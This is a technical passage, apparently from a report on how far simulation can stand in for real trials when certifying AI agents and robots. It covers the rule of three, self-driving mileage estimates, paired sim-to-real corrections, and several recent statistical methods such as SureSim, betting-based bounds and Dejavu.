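The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a similar approach to companies that submit simulation results for a device. FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) covers models built on physics or known mechanisms. It does not apply to standalone machine-learning models, as MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions* points out. Video models and language models that play customers would therefore fall outside it, although influence and consequence matter just as much for them. (The UN's credibility assessment for driving simulators also ties the required quality to the risk.)

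A diabetes simulator shows how much the context of use matters. People with type 1 diabetes can wear a pump whose software reads a glucose sensor and decides how much insulin to give. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death. In 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padua, with 300 virtual patients, as a substitute for animal tests of this kind of software, but not for human trials.

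The simulator had a great deal of influence on whether a controller was judged safe enough to try on a few volunteers. A wrong answer would probably do limited harm, because doctors would be watching the volunteers and could give them sugar. Animal tests were also an imperfect guide, since animals process glucose differently from people. The simulator had much less influence on whether to sell the controller, because that decision would depend mostly on results from human trials. This caution was sensible, since the developers revised the simulator in 2013 to account for new findings about how the body responds to low blood sugar, the most likely danger from a faulty controller.

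V&V 40 helps a manager see which decisions need more evidence, but someone still has to work out what a given number of tests can show.

### What trials without a failure can show

If an agent fails a share p of the time and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

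If an agent completes n independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the bound is about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean trials.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles Americans drove. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse than human drivers. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years, if the rate were the same as for human drivers.

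Injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without one would be enough. But a real fleet will eventually injure someone, and then it needs many more miles. The developer would also replace the software many times in 12.5 years, and the early miles might be weak evidence about the latest version. Even if nobody had died in a crash during the 127 million driverless miles that Waymo had reported by September 2025, the upper bound would have been about 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, over twice the human rate in 2013.

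This arithmetic ignores everything the developer knew about the car before it drove. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, calls that unrealistic because nobody would put a car on the road without good reason to think it safe. The researcher who wrote the post had revisited the problem with colleagues, asking instead how much the driving adds to earlier confidence.

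Suppose a car is either ten times as safe as a human driver or half as safe, and it drives 30 million miles without a death. Someone who was 90% sure beforehand that it was the safer kind should now be 94% sure, and someone who was 50% sure should now be 65% sure. They still differ because of what they believed before the test, so strong claims remain hard to prove.

Simulation can add to that earlier confidence, but as with the aquifer forecasts, a pass is weak evidence if an unsafe car would probably have passed too.

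### What a million simulated passes add

The real failure rate has two parts, one from scenarios that the agent passes in simulation and one from scenarios that it fails:

P(real failure) = P(simulated pass) × P(real failure | simulated pass) + P(simulated failure) × P(real failure | simulated failure).

The false clearance risk, P(real failure | simulated pass), is the probability that the agent fails in a real case that it passes in simulation. Suppose the bank's agent passes a million simulated conversations without a failure. By the rule of three, its simulated failure rate is at most three in a million with 95% confidence, so the conversations it would fail in simulation can add no more than that to its real failure rate. The real failure rate therefore depends almost entirely on the false clearance risk, which only paired trials can measure.

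If the bank runs 300 paired trials and all of them are clean, the false clearance risk is at most about 1%. The real failure rate is then at most

1 × 1% + 0.0003% × 1 ≈ 1%.

The bank would have got the same bound from the 300 real trials alone. Ten million more simulated passes would not lower it. To support a rate of one in 10,000, the bank would need 30,000 real trials without a failure.

At a failure rate of 1%, confusing answers that each take $2 of staff time to fix would cost the bank at most two cents per conversation. At the same rate, transfers to the wrong account that lose $500 on average could cost it $5 for every transfer made. Reducing that to five cents would require a failure rate of one in 10,000, so the bank would probably do better to have a person approve the transfers.

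The million simulated runs may still have been worth doing, because they probably helped developers find and repair faults, which made it more likely that the 300 real trials would show no failures. The calculation also assumes that the bank knows nothing else about the simulator. If the mock bank runs the same account software as the real one, the bank has good reason to expect the same balance after the same transfer, but it has no such reason to expect a simulated customer to behave like a real one.

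Testers can also reduce the number of simulated runs by concentrating on dangerous situations. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, describes a procedure for this. A statistical model learns from early results where the agent is likely to fail, and the testers then run more scenarios there. They correct for this by giving each scenario the weight

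(its frequency in real use) / (its frequency in the test).

If a situation occurs once in 10,000 real drives but makes up half the test, each failure in it counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The testers also include some ordinary scenarios in case the statistical model is wrong about where failures are likely. DNV tried the method on simulations of a car following another car and of a drone holding its height. In both, the method gave tighter bounds than random sampling.

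DNV acknowledges that the bound still depends on how well the simulator or test rig matches the real system. With targeted simulation, a low simulated failure rate takes less work to establish, but in the bank example that rate was already close to zero.

Choosing the real trials from near misses in simulation could help more. Suppose near misses make up 5% of all scenarios, and the bank runs its 300 real trials only on those. If all 300 are clean, the failure rate on near misses is at most about 1% (with 95% confidence), so they add at most 5% × 1% = 0.05% to the overall failure rate. But the bank then has no evidence from real trials about the other 95% of scenarios, where a fault that the simulator leaves out would appear.

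### Correcting a simulated average

Simulation adds more when the agent sometimes fails, and when its simulated failures help predict its real ones. The tester can then run a large number of simulated trials and use a few paired ones to correct the average:

estimate = average simulated score over all runs + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired trials.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 10,000 simulated runs. In 100 paired trials, it succeeds 78 times in simulation and 70 times in reality. Subtracting that 8-point gap from 80% gives an estimated real success rate of 72%. The real trials alone would have given 70%, but the robot's simulated success rate was 78% in those 100 scenarios and 80% overall, which suggests they were slightly harder than usual. The estimate corrects for that.

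The correction removes the simulator's average bias, so the simulator can be consistently optimistic without doing any harm. How much precision it adds depends on the correlation ρ between real and simulated scores in individual paired trials. A statistician can multiply the simulated part by a weight chosen to minimise the error. With unlimited simulation, each real trial is then worth

1 / (1 − ρ²)

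trials without a simulator. Without the weight, and if real and simulated scores vary by the same amount, it is worth 1 / (2 − 2ρ).

| Correlation between paired results | Value of one real trial, with the best weight | Value without a weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 5.0 |

If simulated and real results have a correlation of 0.9, combining them makes an estimate from 100 real trials as precise as one from about 530 real trials alone. At a correlation of 0.3, the equivalent is 110 trials, and a tester who doesn't down-weight the simulated results would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the simulator.

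The high correlations that robotics teams report for their simulators shouldn't be used in this formula. Most of them compare the average scores of different policies or tasks, and averaging hides disagreement between simulated and real results on individual runs. In the 23 track tests of a self-driving car by Fremont and colleagues, the correlation between individual simulated and real verdicts is about 0.6, which would make each track run worth about 1.6 runs without the simulator. This figure is only illustrative, because the team chose its scenarios deliberately. The smart-home simulator that passed every light could not have added any evidence, because its verdicts never varied.

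A high correlation is especially hard to achieve when failures are rare. ρ² is then roughly the share of real failures that the simulator catches multiplied by the share of simulated failures that are real. If a simulator catches 90% of real failures but only 10% of its simulated failures are real, ρ² is 0.09 and the correlation is 0.3. That simulator would be useful for finding faults, but it would make 100 real trials only as informative as 110. A correlation of 0.9 requires both shares to be about 90%.

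The formula also doesn't help with the bank's 300 clean trials. It uses the spread of the differences between paired results to calculate how precisely a tester can estimate an average. If the bank has seen no differences, it can't measure their spread and has to fall back on the rule of three.

### SureSim and the number of real trials it saves

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) turns this correction into a procedure called SureSim. It gives a range for the real average score, and the range is valid even with few trials, provided that all scenarios are independent draws from the same distribution and the testers pick the paired ones at random.

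The team tested a robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. One policy had learned from 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate, and the team wanted to know how well it would handle other objects. The policy earned partial credit for steps such as grasping the object. Since a tiny change in position can decide whether a grasp works, the team ran 20 slightly different simulated starting positions for each real one and averaged the results.

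With 60 paired objects, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed the 90% range for the average score from 0.187 to 0.160 and saved more than 25% of the real trials. This is useful, but by the formula each real trial should have been worth about two, which is a much larger gain. Part of the difference is probably because a guarantee that holds for small samples requires a wider range. SureSim also doesn't weight the simulated scores.

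The results for a second policy, the general-purpose π0, are a reason for caution. When the team placed objects at four starting positions, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.59, and simulation saved more than 20% of the real trials. Without the fourth position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation saved no trials. Most of the correlation seems to have arisen because the fourth position was harder than the others both in simulation and in reality. A tester could have got much of the same benefit without a simulator by fixing the number of real trials at each position in advance.

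The experiment also met SureSim's main assumption only approximately. The extra simulated objects came from online collections of 3D models, while the real objects came from a different collection. The team removed online models with no real counterpart, but if the remaining ones were easier to grasp, the simulated average would be too high and the paired trials would not reveal the error.

A narrower range can be less reliable. Badithela and colleagues also tried an older method, control variates, in an experiment where one simulator stood in for reality. At 90% confidence, it gave a narrower range than real trials alone, but the range contained the true average less often as the team added simulated runs.

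### Assuming a limit on the gap

A tester can avoid paired trials altogether by assuming that reality is at most a certain amount worse than the simulator. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, show how to do this. If the real failure rate exceeds the simulated rate by no more than α, then

upper bound on real rate = upper bound on simulated rate + α.

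One experiment tested bounds for a simulated four-legged robot by making its starting position more or less variable than the bounds assumed. Whenever the failure rate rose by no more than α, the bounds held at least as often as guaranteed.

Suppose the bank sets α at 0.1%. With a million clean simulated runs, the bound on the real failure rate is 0.1003%. Reaching that bound without the simulator would take about 3,000 clean real trials. But almost all of the bound comes from the assumed value of α. If the bank had only its 300 clean paired trials to justify α, it could not set α below about 1%, and the bound would be no better than the one it started with.

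Vincent and colleagues accept that choosing α may be difficult. An engineer might defend a small value for a braking system with well-understood physics and measured parts. A small value would be much harder to defend for simulated customers, because the agents in the studies with human participants did up to 14 points worse with people than with the simulation.

The gap between simulator and reality can also vary from one situation to another. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) estimate a separate limit on the gap for each state of a robot and each command, so a designer can leave a wider margin where the simulator is less accurate. An earlier version of the method assumed that the simulator gave the same result every time. A small wheeled robot designed with that version hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000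 runs in a simulator with random variation.

The new method allows for this randomness, but its guarantee connects a simple set of equations to a detailed simulator. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that this simulator is close to reality, which a certifier needs to establish.

### Using simulators to place bets

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, use simulators in a way that can't make the guarantee false. They imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against one possible value of the real failure rate, m. After each real trial, the gambler's money is multiplied by

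1 + λ(y − m),

where y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and λ is the stake, which the gambler fixes before seeing the result. If m is the true rate, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. A tester runs this game for every possible m and rules out each value at which the gambler gets to $20. The values that remain form a 95% range for the true rate.

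The simulators only help choose the stakes. Each predicts the average and spread of the real results, and the method gradually gives more weight to those that predict well. A bad simulator leads to bad bets, so the gambler makes money slowly and the range stays wide, but the range is still valid. The tester may also check the range after every trial and stop once it is narrow enough, which would invalidate most ordinary confidence intervals.

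In tests on invented data and three kinds of robot, the ranges were on average about 52% narrower than those from older methods. With 30 or fewer real trials, they were about 32% narrower. These gains are large, but they don't show that simulating a robot's physics helps that much. The experiments that reused old test records used invented probability distributions as "simulators", with no model of the robot. When a humanoid robot followed joystick commands, three versions of a physics simulator narrowed the range faster at the start than much larger sets of such distributions, but did about as well overall. Much of the improvement may therefore come from betting well, even without a realistic simulator.

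Betting can't beat the rule of three either. The boldest stake that the rules allow against a failure rate of m is λ = −1/(1 − m). It multiplies the gambler's money by 1/(1 − m) after each clean trial and loses everything at the first failure. After n clean trials the gambler has reached $20 only if

(1 − m)ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which is the rule of three again. Even a perfect simulator could not use the bank's 300 clean trials to rule out a failure rate of 0.9%.

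### Testing a new agent on the old agent's records

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, propose a safety test that does not use the simulator. Their method, Dejavu, is for an organisation that already has a safe agent at work and has trained a replacement in simulation. Before the replacement acts in the real world, Dejavu uses records of the current agent to estimate how the replacement would have performed.

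The estimate works by reweighting those records. Suppose that when a transfer looks doubtful, the bank's current agent asks for a second confirmation 80% of the time and skips it 20% of the time. The new agent would ask 40% of the time and skip it 60% of the time. A record in which the current agent skipped the confirmation then counts three times (60/20), and one in which it asked counts half (40/80). For a longer record, the weights multiply:

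weight = product over steps of P(new agent takes the action) / P(current agent takes the action).

The bank approves the new agent once the upper bound on its average harm, calculated from the weighted records, is below a fixed limit. No simulator, however bad, can make an unsafe agent pass more often than the stated error rate. But a poor simulator produces new agents that need more real data to be approved, or that never pass.

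Dejavu's guarantee also holds over an unlimited series of replacements. If every test had a 5% chance of approving an unsafe agent, a company that kept updating would eventually approve one. Tangri and Calliess instead divide a fixed total risk among the tests. In the simplest version, a total of 7.5% gives 3.75% to the first test, 1.25% to the second and 0.625% to the third, and the shares never add up to more than 7.5%. The full method also lets later tests use whatever is left over from an approved agent's test.

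The experiments covered three tasks, including a running robot with a speed limit and an agent crossing a frozen lake. Agents trained with the method stayed within the safety limit and improved more than agents trained with the other safe methods. An agent that learned directly in the working environment improved most but often broke the limit. However, the "real" environments were also simulations, and the two robot tasks each used up to 10 million steps of "real" data.

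Dejavu needs so much data mainly because the weights multiply. If the bank's current agent skipped ten confirmations in one record, that record would get a weight of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and a few such records could decide the result. Dejavu therefore requires a known cap on the weights, so in practice the new agent must behave much like the current one.

Like OpenAI's replays of old conversations, the method does not help evaluate abilities that only the new agent has. The guarantee also covers only average harm, so an agent that very rarely does something terrible could pass if it is otherwise harmless.

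### When the scenarios or the agent change

The four methods fail in different ways when their assumptions are wrong:

| Method | What has to be true | What a poor simulator does |
|---|---|---|
| SureSim | Real and simulated scenarios come from the same distribution, and testers choose the pairs at random | Saves few real trials or none |
| Assumed gap | Reality is worse than the simulator by no more than the stated amount | Can make the bound false |
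| Betting | Real trials are independent and typical of later use | Leaves the range wide |
| Dejavu | The current agent is safe, conditions stay the same, and the new agent acts much like it | Delays approval or prevents it |

A bound from real trials applies to the mix of scenarios in those trials. Suppose a delivery robot's false clearance risk is 1% by day and 10% at night. If 5% of its trips are at night, the overall risk is about 1.5%. If the share of night trips later rises to 40%, the overall risk rises to 4.6%, although neither the robot nor the simulator has changed. The company could calculate the new risk in advance if it had kept separate results for day and night, but not from the overall figure alone.

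Retraining the agent does more damage, because it can change the relationship between simulated and real results. Take an agent that fails 10% of its simulated scenarios. Of those, 60% also fail in reality, and the false clearance risk for the others is 1%. The real failure rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60% = 6.9%.

Here the simulator is informative, with a correlation of about 0.7, and SureSim would save some real trials. Now the developers train the agent until it passes every simulated scenario. Some of the repairs are genuine, but others exploit errors in the simulator, and 20% of the scenarios that used to fail in simulation still fail in reality. The real failure rate falls to

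0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%.

The agent is much safer than before, but the simulator now clears everything. As a result, the correlation has disappeared and the false clearance risk has risen from 1% to 2.9%. A developer who relied on the old paired trials would report a failure rate of 1%.

Using the old trials to correct the simulated average can also go wrong after an agent is retrained. The robot that scored 80% in simulation had a correction of −8 points. If retraining raises its simulated score to 95%, the old correction gives an estimate of 87%, whatever its real score is now. Chen and Weng's method avoids this mistake because it counts only real results as evidence, but those results have to come from the retrained robot.

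Developers who test many versions and keep the best need a further adjustment, because the best result may have been luck. Vincent and colleagues show that if each of m versions has a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ, the lowest of those bounds may hold with a probability of only (1 − δ)ᵐ. For 20 versions and 95% bounds, that is 36%. When they chose among 20 plans for a simulated hand turning an egg, the uncorrected bound on the chosen plan was wrong more often than the 20% they had allowed.

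When the agent to be deployed is chosen from several tested versions, the bound on each version's failure rate has to be stricter. With 20 versions, each bound has to hold with a probability of about 99.7% for the chosen version's bound to hold with a probability of 95%. The rule of three then becomes roughly a rule of six, so 300 real trials of the chosen version without a failure support an upper bound of 2% on its failure rate instead of 1%.

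This correction assumes the developers finalized the versions before the trials. If they repair the agent after it fails a real trial, they need fresh scenarios for the next test, because they used the old ones to adjust it.
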